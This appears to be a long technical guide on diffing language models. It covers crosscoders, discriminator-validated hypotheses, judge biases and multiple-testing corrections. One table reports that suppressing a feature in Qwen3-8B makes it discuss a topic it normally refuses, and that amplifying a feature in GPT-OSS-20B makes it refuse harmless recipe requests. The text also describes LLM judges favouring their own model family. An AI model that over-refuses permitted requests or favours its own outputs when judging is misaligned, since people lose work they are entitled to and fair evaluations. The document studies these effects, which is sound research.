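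Even with the new rule, the crosscoder misses some of the differences between the models. All its features together closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, and the activity it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post from the same team, describes a simpler way to compare a model with its modified version, by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on one model's activity minus the other's. This method closed 88% of the gap.

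### Comparing models with different architectures

Subtracting one model's internal activations from another's works only if the two sets correspond number by number, and those of unrelated models don't. A crosscoder can compare unrelated models because it has a separate decoder for each, but it tends to learn features the models share rather than features specific to one. This is because it can learn only a limited number of features, and a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models instead of just one.

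Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this also makes model-specific features harder to understand. When they compared a base model with a modified version, the model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. Simulations suggested that a model-specific feature is learned only if it combines several concepts. Reserving about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for shared concepts, and penalising those features less, made most of the model-specific ones interpretable.

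*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Jiralerspong and Bricken, goes further with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides its features into three groups before training: shared, specific to model A and specific to model B. It rebuilds each model's activity from the shared features and that model's own features. Since a model's own features are never used to rebuild the other model's activity, training doesn't push them to become shared. Anthropic compares the result to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no translation.

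The training text was half web pages and half chatbot conversations. Different models split text into different tokens, so Jiralerspong and Bricken matched up the tokens that covered the same stretch of text, which gave 100 million pairs. They reserved 5% of the features for the specific groups in their main comparisons and found these features, among others:

| Feature | Model | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
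|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) | Qwen3-8B | Strongly pro-government statements | The model discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do |
| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 8B | Claims of American superiority | No notable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | The model refuses even a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | The model attempts the protected text but mostly invents it |

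One comparison paired Qwen with Llama, and another paired GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model had its own CCP feature, and GPT-OSS-20B also had a feature that made it identify itself as ChatGPT.

In this design, a length of zero in the other model is no longer evidence that it lacks the feature, because the designers fixed the length at zero. In simulations with known features, the new crosscoder recovered more of the features specific to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Some of these were shared features that had ended up in a group meant for one model's features. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked their findings in other ways.

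They first amplified or suppressed each feature while the model was writing, a technique called steering. They steered the CCP and American exceptionalism features at several strengths on 30 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the responses. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

The researchers then tested whether each feature had an equivalent in the other model that the crosscoder had missed. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activity to the other's, used it to translate the feature, and steered each model with its own version of the feature. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. All the features in the table scored 5, the maximum.

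Anthropic repeated the training for the Qwen and Llama comparison and reports that the CCP feature reappeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Three runs used the same settings with different random seeds. Of the other two, one reserved only 1% of the features for the specific groups and the other only 3%. Narrower features, about subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three of the five runs.

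The steering results support some of these findings more than others. Suppressing the CCP and copyright features changed the models' normal behaviour. The American exceptionalism feature had an effect only when amplified, and Llama's normal answer was balanced. This shows that Llama has a feature that can produce such claims, but not that Llama makes them more often than Qwen in ordinary use. Finding a feature in only one model also doesn't show that the other model lacks the related knowledge. Llama may know the CCP's positions well but represent them differently.

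Jiralerspong and Bricken used automated descriptions to pick out potentially concerning features before testing them, so the published features are a small selection from thousands of candidates. Earlier research had led them to expect the ideological features. The copyright feature surprised them, so it is the best evidence that the method can find a difference nobody had listed. The method does not show whether a developer trained a behaviour deliberately, and Anthropic says it has not yet applied the method to frontier models.

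### What the SimPO percentages count

Feature counts can be mistaken for measures of ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to compare Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's chat model, with a version trained further by SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour the kind of response people prefer. According to the abstract, SimPO's features "predominantly enhance" instruction-following by 151.7% and safety mechanisms by 32.8%, while the emphasis on managing hallucinations fell by 68.5%.

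These percentages do not measure performance. Boughorbel and colleagues compared each chat model with the base model they share, and found 113 features specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus read the texts that activated each feature most strongly, described what they had in common and sorted the features into 30 categories. The percentages give the relative change in each category's share of the features. The shares match totals of 112 and 89, slightly fewer than the numbers reported, which makes it possible to work out the probable counts:

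| Category | Share in original | Share in SimPO version | Reported change | Probable number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.79% | 4.49% | +151.7% | 2 and 4 |
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 and 8 |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 and 19 |
| Model self-reference | 8.04% | 4.49% | −44.1% | 9 and 4 |
| Hallucination detection | 3.57% | 1.12% | −68.5% | 4 and 1 |

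The SimPO version has one more safety feature than the original. The share of safety features rose by a third mainly because the total number of features fell. The increase in instruction following comes from two extra features, a change with a p-value of about 0.41 under Fisher's exact test. Even that test assumes that a new training run would produce the same features, and work on sparse autoencoders suggests that many would differ. A model with one broad feature for invented facts may also be as good at detecting them as a model with four narrow ones.

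Human votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) only partly match the feature counts. Boughorbel and colleagues link a fall in code and mathematics features to the LMArena scores, but in the scores they print, the SimPO version gained 19 points on coding, or 6 after an adjustment for style. Its mathematics score fell by 12 points, but only after the adjustment. They also mention lower scores in Japanese and Korean that no feature reflected, possibly because the crosscoder's training text contained too little of those languages. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish that the feature changes caused the performance changes.

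Their first attempt, a crosscoder trained directly on the two chat models, found no features specific to either model. They suggest that SimPO adjusted existing features instead of creating new ones. Alternatively, the crosscoder may not have been sensitive enough to find them. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow training, even with BatchTopK or dedicated groups of features. A small, rare change adds little to the total reconstruction error, so learning a feature for it would barely reduce that error.

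Their version adds a second error to the training objective:

extra error = ‖(B's activity − A's activity) − (the difference rebuilt from non-shared features)‖²

The crosscoder can reduce this error only by using non-shared features to represent what changed. Kassem and colleagues also include text generated by the two models in its training data. The original model answers half of 200,000 prompts, the modified model answers the other half, and all the responses are passed through both models. These responses make up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens and give the crosscoder more examples of what changed between the models.

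### Access, cost and kinds of difference

The methods differ in what they require and in what they are likely to find:

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Differences it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Responses | 3,000 responses for a comparison like that of Kempf and colleagues | Behaviour that is common on that kind of prompt |
| Agent | Responses to new prompts during the search | Up to 5,000 responses over 50 runs, if each turn uses one prompt | Behaviour that one model shows almost always under a narrow condition |
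| Crosscoder | Internal activity of both models | 100 to 200 million tokens of text for each model to read, plus training and labelling | Concepts that one model represents differently, even if its responses rarely show them |

At about 500 tokens each, 3,000 responses total 1.5 million tokens. Two models that each read 100 million tokens process more than 100 times as many, although reading a token takes less compute than generating one. Access is often a tighter limit than compute, because outsiders can use an agent on a commercial model, but only the developer can train a crosscoder on it.

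A fixed prompt set is also the only one of the three methods that directly estimates how often a difference occurs. Findings from the other two can be used to choose its prompts. To follow up on the copyright feature, for example, one could ask both models for song lyrics, poems and passages from novels, and count how often each refuses. Including older works whose copyright has expired would show whether the model that refuses more often distinguishes them from works still under copyright.

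## Checking a candidate difference on fresh data

Candidates that look convincing in a search often fail on fresh data. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues measured how often this happens with image slices in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs, each chosen by one of two slice discovery methods or at random from a model's errors. The students described the kind of photograph in which they thought the model failed to recognise an object. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on a new sample of photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than usual, and 51% of the 136 descriptions they could test met this standard.

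Descriptions that closely fit the original photographs were no more reliable than descriptions overall. For the two slice discovery methods, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the members of a group that the model got wrong and leave out those it got right. "Broccoli on pizza" could then match every photograph in a slice even if the model usually recognises broccoli on pizza. The study was small and used images, but the same problem can arise in searches that compare language models, because they also select for large gaps.

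### The steps of a check

A check on fresh data has six steps:

1. Rewrite the candidate as a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.
2. Hold out whole prompts, with all their responses.
3. Hide which model wrote each response.
4. Have a judge score the held-out responses against the hypothesis.
5. Test whether the scores differ between the models by more than chance.
6. Count the behaviour directly if a program can recognise it.

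Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated most of this for comparing an original model, A, with a modified version, B. They used three prompt sets: Persona, in which models are asked whether they would say each of 1,000 statements in each of 135 categories; TruthfulQA, with 817 questions about common misconceptions; and BOLD, with 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia for the model to complete. They treated each Persona category as a context and clustered similar prompts to form 15 contexts from TruthfulQA and 50 from BOLD. For each context, GPT-5 read about 20 responses from each model and wrote one hypothesis, which gave 200 hypotheses per comparison.

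A vague claim such as "Model B gives better advice" is hard to disprove, so it needs rewriting before it is tested. A testable version states the behaviour, the kind of prompt and which model is expected to show the behaviour more often, as in "When a user asks which of two products to buy, model B names one more often than model A." Some of the hypotheses that Pope and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA described the kinds of mistakes each model made without making the direction of the difference clear. These hypotheses failed when a judge could tell the models apart but matched the responses to the wrong ones.

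**Holding out prompts.** Responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. Suppose B usually mentions digestion when asked the TruthfulQA question about what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, and A does not. If some of these responses are used to find differences and the rest to check them, "B mentions digestion more often" may pass the check even though it describes only one question. Pope and colleagues therefore kept all responses to a prompt on the same side of the split.

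TruthfulQA has few questions, so Pope and colleagues sampled 20 to 100 responses to each. In one comparison they scored 400 responses per hypothesis. A context holds only about 54 questions, so each question supplied at least seven of those responses on average. Their test treats the 400 responses as independent observations, the same mistake as in EvalTree's test. Averaging each model's scores on each question before testing would avoid this.

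Labels saying which model produced a text can change a judge's scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated selections of story elements on a 7-point scale. Average scores were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the label read "your own selection" than when it named another language model, whichever model had made the selection. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model wrote the text. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), however, Anthropic's judge favoured texts labelled as a rival's work, while Google's judge marked them down. Since the direction of the bias is hard to predict, removing the labels is safer than correcting for them.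 The judge should not know the expected answer either, and Kempf and colleagues did not tell theirs which model the hypothesis favoured.

**Scoring.** A judge can compare two responses or score one at a time. Criteria such as "more formal" are easier to apply in a comparison, but the order of the responses can affect the verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models choose the better of two responses, then repeated each comparison in the opposite order. The verdict changed in 55.4% of cases. Kempf and colleagues randomised the order, which stops it from favouring one model but leaves the verdicts noisy.

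Pope and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring one response at a time. Their judge, a Qwen3 model they call the discriminator, received the hypothesis, a prompt and one held-out response to it, then output a score from 0 (certainly from model B) to 100 (certainly from model A).

### AUC and the rank test

Suppose the discriminator scores four responses from each model:

| Model | Scores |
|---|---|
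| A | 90, 75, 60, 40 |
| B | 70, 45, 30, 10 |

The AUC is the chance that a random response from A scores higher than a random response from B, with a tie counting as half. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. A's scores of 90 and 75 each beat all four of B's, 60 beats three and 40 beats two. A's response scores higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, about 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

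The Mann-Whitney test checks whether this could easily be luck. If the hypothesis were useless, every set of four scores from the eight would be equally likely to belong to A. There are 70 such sets, and seven of them give A at least 13 wins, so the one-sided p-value is 7/70 = 0.10. Even a perfect separation, with an AUC of 1, would have a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014.

With more responses, a much weaker separation is enough. For *N* responses, half from each model, the smallest AUC that passes a single one-sided test at 0.05 is roughly:

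0.5 + 1.645 / √(3*N*)

This gives 0.59 for 120 responses and 0.55 for 400. Pope and colleagues then applied a stricter threshold that limits the expected share of false findings among their validated hypotheses to 5%.

AUC can understate rare differences. Suppose A shows a behaviour in 10% of its responses, B never does, and the scores of all the other responses are random. The AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, even though the behaviour identifies A perfectly whenever it appears. Kempf and colleagues therefore report two numbers. Frequency is the share of held-out prompts on which the judge finds the behaviour, and accuracy is how often, on those prompts, the hypothesis names the right model. The two combine into a single difference:

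difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour found on 10% of prompts with 100% accuracy and one found on every prompt with 55% accuracy both give a difference of 10 points, but they describe very different models. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. That is 17 of 500 prompts, all in the predicted direction. Such a result would happen by chance about once in 130,000 tries, yet scoring single responses for the same hypothesis would give an AUC of only about 0.52.

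### Counting the behaviour directly

Counting a behaviour directly avoids relying on a judge. When Kempf and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, their judge found the table behaviour on 11.4% of held-out prompts, close to the 13.2-percentage-point increase they counted. This suggests that the judge was accurate, although tables are among the easiest things to recognise. The researchers also counted how many responses used LaTeX, a notation for mathematical formulas, and found a rise from 5.2% to 11.1%.

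Many comparisons need both text-pattern matching and a judge. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping in language models, scored four of its seven tasks by matching text patterns. It used a judge for the other three, which included long free-form responses, and two people checked a sample of 150 verdicts.

### Three modified models

Pope and colleagues applied their procedure to three modifications. Reasoning distillation trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by altering its weights directly. Unlearning trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The results are averages over three runs. Cross-context AUC measures how well a hypothesis works on responses from other contexts.

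| Modification | Prompt set | Hypotheses validated | AUC within context | AUC across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 108 of 135 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Reasoning distillation | BOLD | 25.3 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Reasoning distillation | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 41 of 135 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 37.3 of 50 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
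| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 0 of 135 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 10 of 50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 0.7 of 15 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The paper's main text attributes 25 findings about distillation to TruthfulQA and 13 to BOLD. This must be an error, because TruthfulQA produced only 15 hypotheses.

The counts are not directly comparable, because Pope and colleagues scored 120 responses per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. The unlearning test was therefore the most sensitive, so its lack of findings on Persona is more informative. By the paper's formula, a hypothesis with a true AUC of about 0.62 would have had an 80% chance of passing, even if it had been the only real difference among the 135 hypotheses. That none passed suggests GPT-5 wrote no hypothesis that separated the models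 much better than that, though the models could still differ in a way GPT-5 failed to describe.

On BOLD, the model that had unlearned Harry Potter was more likely to leave blanks, give generic answers or get people's roles wrong. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. Completing sentences about real people and institutions requires specific facts, so these prompts could reveal a general loss of factual detail that questions about values would not.

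As a strange side effect of knowledge editing, the edited model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. On prompts about entertainers, it recast them as exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination. The hypothesis describing this had an AUC of 0.88 in its own context but 0.56 elsewhere, as expected for a hypothesis about entertainers. The drift extended beyond those prompts, and GPT-5's summary of one run cited 30 validated hypotheses, from all three prompt sets, as evidence of it.

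One of the ten edits changed Abel Seyler's home at the time of his death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Another placed a different man's death in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. Pope and colleagues suggest that these edits spilled over into unrelated topics. This is plausible, and repeating the edits with Lima in place of Tirana would test it. If they are right, the drift should then move towards Peru. Counting how often each model names these countries would also measure the effect without a judge. On a conventional test, which compares the probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" to Persona statements, the edits caused an average shift of only about 0.015.

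### Changing the discriminator

Pope and colleagues repeated the three comparisons with two other discriminators. The paper gives averages per prompt set, which correspond to these totals out of 200 hypotheses:

| Discriminator | Reasoning distillation | Knowledge editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 158 | 88 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 160 | 42 | 1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 134 | 50 | 2 |

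Pope and colleagues conclude that their broad findings do not depend on the discriminator, because all three put the modifications in the same order. That conclusion is fair for distillation, but GPT-5 nano and Gemini validated only about half as many hypotheses as Qwen for editing, and almost none for unlearning. On the BOLD hypotheses about unlearning, the discriminators also disagreed about which were strongest. Qwen's AUCs had a correlation of 0.24 with GPT-5 nano's and 0.56 with Gemini's, compared with 0.85 and 0.89 for editing.

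Qwen's extra findings are unlikely to be noise. It had no information about which model wrote each response, so random mistakes would have pulled its AUCs towards 0.5. It may be better at detecting small differences. But if only one discriminator can use a sentence to separate the models, that discriminator may be responding to something other than what the sentence describes.

### What a validated hypothesis establishes

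A hypothesis is validated if reading it helps a discriminator tell which model wrote a response to a new prompt. Pope and colleagues state that validation does not mean every clause of the hypothesis is accurate. Their procedure tends to produce long sentences that combine differences in tone, style and content, because each extra cue can help the discriminator.

A hypothesis can therefore pass even if part of it is false. Suppose the hypothesis is "B's responses are shorter and more formal", but B's responses are shorter and no more formal. The discriminator can identify B by length alone, so the hypothesis passes.

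Shortening a hypothesis and scoring it again gives some idea of which wording matters. Pope and colleagues did this for selected hypotheses. For distillation, the AUC of a hypothesis from the narcissism category fell from 0.90 to 0.75, so the omitted details had helped the discriminator. The AUC of one about attitudes to LGBTQ rights rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.75. These scores are for whole summaries, so they don't show whether any particular clause is true.

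Testing the clauses separately requires a different question. Instead of asking which model a response matches, the judge should decide whether the response shows one stated behaviour:

1. Split the hypothesis into single claims.
2. Turn each claim into a question that does not mention either model, such as "Does the response leave a blank for the user to fill in?"
3. Answer each question for both models' responses to a new set of held-out prompts, because the earlier set has already been used to select the hypothesis.
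4. Compare the models' rates, with a correction for the number of claims.

Suppose someone does this for the unlearning hypothesis, with 200 responses from each model, and gets these invented results:

| Claim about the modified model | Original | Modified | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a blank | 4% | 16% | 0.0001 |
| Gives a generic statement instead of a fact | 30% | 41% | 0.02 |
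| Gives someone the wrong profession | 22% | 23% | 0.8 |

With three claims, a simple correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The claim about blanks passes, the one about generic statements narrowly misses and needs more data, and the one about professions has no support. The original sentence could still have passed, because blanks alone would give it an AUC of 0.56, which is enough to pass a single test on 400 responses.

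Another option is to remove one clause at a time and rescore the hypothesis. This identifies the clauses that the discriminator relies on, but it is a poor test of whether a clause is true. If two clauses describe the same habit in different words, removing either may leave the AUC unchanged even though both are true.

It also helps to read responses that contradict each claim. Most tools show users the examples that best support their idea, so Johnson and colleagues recommend that tools retrieve counterexamples. In this case, those are the original model's responses that leave blanks and the modified model's responses that do not.

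### Errors that shrink or create a gap

A judge's mistakes have different effects depending on whether they fall equally on both models. Let *s* be the share of responses with a behaviour that the judge correctly recognises, and *f* the share of responses without it in which the judge wrongly reports it. If both are the same for A and B, then:

measured gap = true gap × (*s* − *f*)

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.43 for a GPT-5.4 judge. If such a judge recognised 90% of real cases, it would measure a true gap of 20 points between two models as 9.4 points. Adding one sentence telling the judge to be conservative raised its kappa with human votes from 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.72 between expert annotators.

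If a judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's, it can report a difference that does not exist. Suppose neither model ever gives unsafe advice, but the judge wrongly reports it in 10% of A's responses and 25% of B's, perhaps because B uses more medical vocabulary. The measured gap would be 15 percentage points. More data would make this gap look more certain, and hiding the models' names would not remove it. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), most disagreements between a judge and human annotators came from superficial keyword matching or leniency, and either could affect one model more than the other. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model separately, without knowing which model wrote the responses.

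### Judges related to one of the models

A judge may favour responses from its own family of models. To measure this, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same family's responses. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Simply measuring how much a judge prefers its own family to the rest would have been misleading. That method gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, mainly because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Both had a bias of 7.6 points when their judges were compared with other judges on the same responses.

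Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, the judges gave each token in their own family's responses about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' responses. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, although that does not prove familiarity was the cause.

Studies disagree about whether hiding names is enough. When Chae and colleagues removed the labels, the judges' preference for their own selections largely disappeared after adjustment for quality and each judge's strictness. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers, hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. The results probably differ because Chae and colleagues' judges rated selections from a fixed list of sentences, which had no writing style to recognise. Medical answers keep their author's style when the name is hidden,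 as do responses in a model comparison.

The effect also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, that some older Claude models hardly did, and that Llama 3 8B marked its own down. All these studies asked judges to rate quality. The bias is probably smaller for concrete hypotheses, such as whether a response contains a table, because they leave less room for favouritism, but none of these studies tested that.

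The risk of favouritism is greatest when the judge is related to only one of the two models. When Kempf and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, any favouritism should have mostly cancelled out. But the judge had also helped write the hypotheses, so it could have repeated its own misreadings when checking them. Pope and colleagues reduced this risk by having GPT-5 write the hypotheses and Qwen test them on models built from Llama.

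### Agreement between judges and people

Judges agree most with people when the question is concrete. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge decided whether responses broke specific rules. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, while the people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

Agreement between several judges is weaker evidence. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three judges and three people rate analyses of human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges' agreement was 0.41 by Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters), while the people's was only 0.09. Each judge's scores correlated weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the people's average. The judges evidently shared a standard that the people did not. But the people barely agreed with one another,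 so their average is not a reliable standard either, and the low correlations may partly reflect how vague "comprehensiveness" is.

A small human trial can detect this problem before the main check. Two people apply the hypothesis to the same 50 or so responses without knowing which model wrote them. If they often disagree, the hypothesis's wording needs to change before a judge scores the rest.

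## How large searches produce false findings, and how to limit them

A search that tests enough categories will find differences between two models that do not differ, even if its judge never makes a mistake. Suppose A and B are the same model under two names. A search compares them on 1,000 categories of 50 prompts each, with no prompt in more than one category, and a judge picks the better response every time. A's true win rate is 50% in every category, but the measured rates vary by chance. Their standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is:

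√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

At the 0.05 threshold, about 5% of the categories will look significant, which makes 50 false findings. (An exact binomial test passes only about 33, because wins come in whole numbers and the nearest cut-off is slightly stricter than 0.05.)

The search then ranks the categories and reports the extremes. The largest of 1,000 independent, normally distributed results lies about 3.2 standard errors above the average, so the best category will show a win rate near 73%, or 36 to 37 wins out of 50. If only that category had been tested, 37 wins would have a p-value of about 0.001.

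On new prompts, that category's expected win rate is 50%, because it ranked first by chance. The tendency of the largest measured differences to overstate the true ones is called the winner's curse.

Real differences shrink too, though not to zero. Suppose the true win rates vary between categories, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation (SD) of 5 points. If both the true rates and the errors are roughly normal, then on average:

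true gap = measured gap × SD² / (SD² + standard error²)

With 50 prompts per category, the multiplier is 25 / (25 + 50), or one third. The best of the 1,000 categories would show a win rate of about 78%, but its true rate would average about 59%. With 500 prompts per category, the multiplier rises to 0.83, so the first estimate would be much closer to the result of a fresh test.

### Why ASICS needed its held-out votes

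In the ASICS comparison of LLaMA 3-70B and Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA's share of wins in a category had to differ from its overall share, 52.45%, by more than 10 percentage points. A category with 17 prompts, the minimum, meets this threshold if LLaMA wins at least 11 or at most 7. If LLaMA's true win rate in the category is also 52.45%, so that there is no real difference, this happens by chance 47% of the time (22.2% for at least 11 wins and 24.6% for at most 7). With 40 prompts, it happens about 21% of the time.

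Passing this filter is therefore almost no evidence of a difference, so the evidence has to come from the held-out votes. Most of the selected gaps shrank on those votes, as expected from the winner's curse.

Sobhani and colleagues corrected their significance tests for five categories, although the search had considered more. This is legitimate because they chose the five without using the held-out votes on which they ran the tests. The correction only has to account for the chance of a false positive in each of those five tests, however many categories the search rejected.

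The same correction would be wrong if the researchers had:

- used the same votes to select the categories and to test them;
- tested more than five categories on the held-out votes and reported only five;
- reworded a category after seeing its held-out result, then tested it again on the same votes;
- tried several random splits and kept the most favourable.

The first problem may affect the BigCodeBench results. If so, the correction should cover every category the search scored. GPT-4o probably solved 22 of 59 network operations tasks, compared with 60.5% of tasks overall. That drop has a p-value of about 0.0004 and would remain significant after a correction for 100 categories. Its drop on web scraping, where it probably solved 19 of 48 tasks, would not remain significant after a correction for 20.

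Held-out estimates can also be somewhat inflated if readers look only at the significant ones. If the category about making text more professional had 96 held-out prompts, its measured gap had to reach about 13 points to pass the 0.01 threshold. If the true gap were 10 points, the category could have passed only if the measured gap was too large.

### Two corrections applied to eight tests

Chung and colleagues illustrate why Slice Finder needs a correction with the example of eight independent tests at the 0.05 threshold. If there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. BehaviorBox's check on freely written text also used eight tests, six of which had p-values below 0.05.

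The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it gives 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625, and only three of the predictions pass.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets a different limit for each result:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the result at rank *k* a limit of (*k* / number of tests) × 0.05.
3. Find the lowest-ranked result that is within its limit.
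4. Accept that result and every result with a smaller p-value, including any that exceeded their own limits.

| Rank | String | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Passes Bonferroni | Passes Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "https" | 0.0000085 | 0.00625 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Tab | 0.000048 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Comma | 0.00073 | 0.01875 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Quotation mark | 0.02 | 0.025 | No | Yes |
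| 5 | Full stop and quotation mark | 0.02 | 0.03125 | No | Yes |
| 6 | Two or more spaces | 0.03 | 0.0375 | No | Yes |
| 7 | HTML code for "less than" | 0.16 | 0.04375 | No | No |
| 8 | "morrow" | None (counted as 1) | 0.05 | No | No |

"Morrow" did not occur in the tested texts, but it still counts as a test because Tjuatja and Neubig had planned it. Leaving it out would not change which predictions pass.

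Bonferroni limits the family-wise error rate, the probability that a set of tests yields at least one false finding. At a level of 0.05, that probability is at most 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among those reported. At the same level, if the tests are independent, that share averages at most 5% over many searches, counting a search with no findings as zero. The share in a single list may be higher, and the findings near the bottom of a list are the most doubtful.

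An uncorrected threshold does not limit either rate. In *SAFFRON*, Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018) imagine a company that runs 1,000 tests in a week at the 0.05 threshold and makes 80 discoveries, 50 of them false. Five in eight discoveries are therefore false, even though each test performed as designed.

Bonferroni suits a search where one false finding would do serious harm, such as a public claim that a rival's model is unsafe. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list that someone will investigate further, and it becomes less strict when there are more real differences to find. With 1,000 tests, Bonferroni requires every p-value to be at most 0.00005, while the limit for the hundredth-smallest p-value under Benjamini-Hochberg is 0.005.

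### What a correction costs in prompts

In the example with 1,000 categories, the Bonferroni correction counts a category as a finding only if A wins at least 40 of 50 prompts, or at most 10. Two identical models would then produce a false finding in only about 2% of searches. But if A's true win rate in a category were 60%, A would reach 40 wins only about once in 450 tries.

The number of prompts needed to detect a true win rate *w* against 50% is roughly:

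*n* = (0.5 × *z* + 0.84 × √(*w*(1 − *w*)))² / (*w* − 0.5)²

Here *z* depends on the significance threshold. It is 1.96 for a single two-sided test at 0.05 and 4.06 with a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, where power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists.

| Tests covered by Bonferroni | Prompts per category at a true rate of 70% | At 60% | At 55% |
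|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 194 | 783 |
| 5 | 70 | 289 | 1,165 |
| 100 | 113 | 463 | 1,865 |
| 1,000 | 146 | 595 | 2,394 |

Going from one test to 1,000 only about triples the number of prompts each category needs. Having 1,000 categories to fill increases the total more. If the categories do not overlap, a search for 60% win rates needs 595,000 prompts. Small differences take many prompts to detect even without a correction for multiple tests, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

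Researchers measuring correctness need fewer questions if they subtract B's score from A's on each question before averaging. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" improvement, because models tend to do badly on the same questions and subtraction removes that shared variation. If the two models' scores have equal variance, the variance of the difference falls by a fraction equal to the correlation between them. Miller's worked example uses a correlation of 0.5 but reports a reduction of one third. This appears to be a mistake, since his formula gives one half. Correcting it lowers his estimate of the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference from 969 to about 727. A search would still need that many questions in every category.

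### Overlapping categories

The corrections so far treat each category as a separate chance of a false finding, but real categories overlap. A search may propose "cover letters", "job applications" and "professional emails", which share many prompts. If model A happens to do well on the shared prompts, all three categories look significant, and a reader may count one chance result as three separate findings.

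Bonferroni's guarantee holds however much the categories overlap, but overlap makes the correction stricter than necessary. Testing ten descriptions of nearly the same prompts is less likely to produce at least one false finding than testing ten separate groups. Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee covers independent tests and some, but not all, kinds of positive dependence, in which one small p-value makes others more likely.

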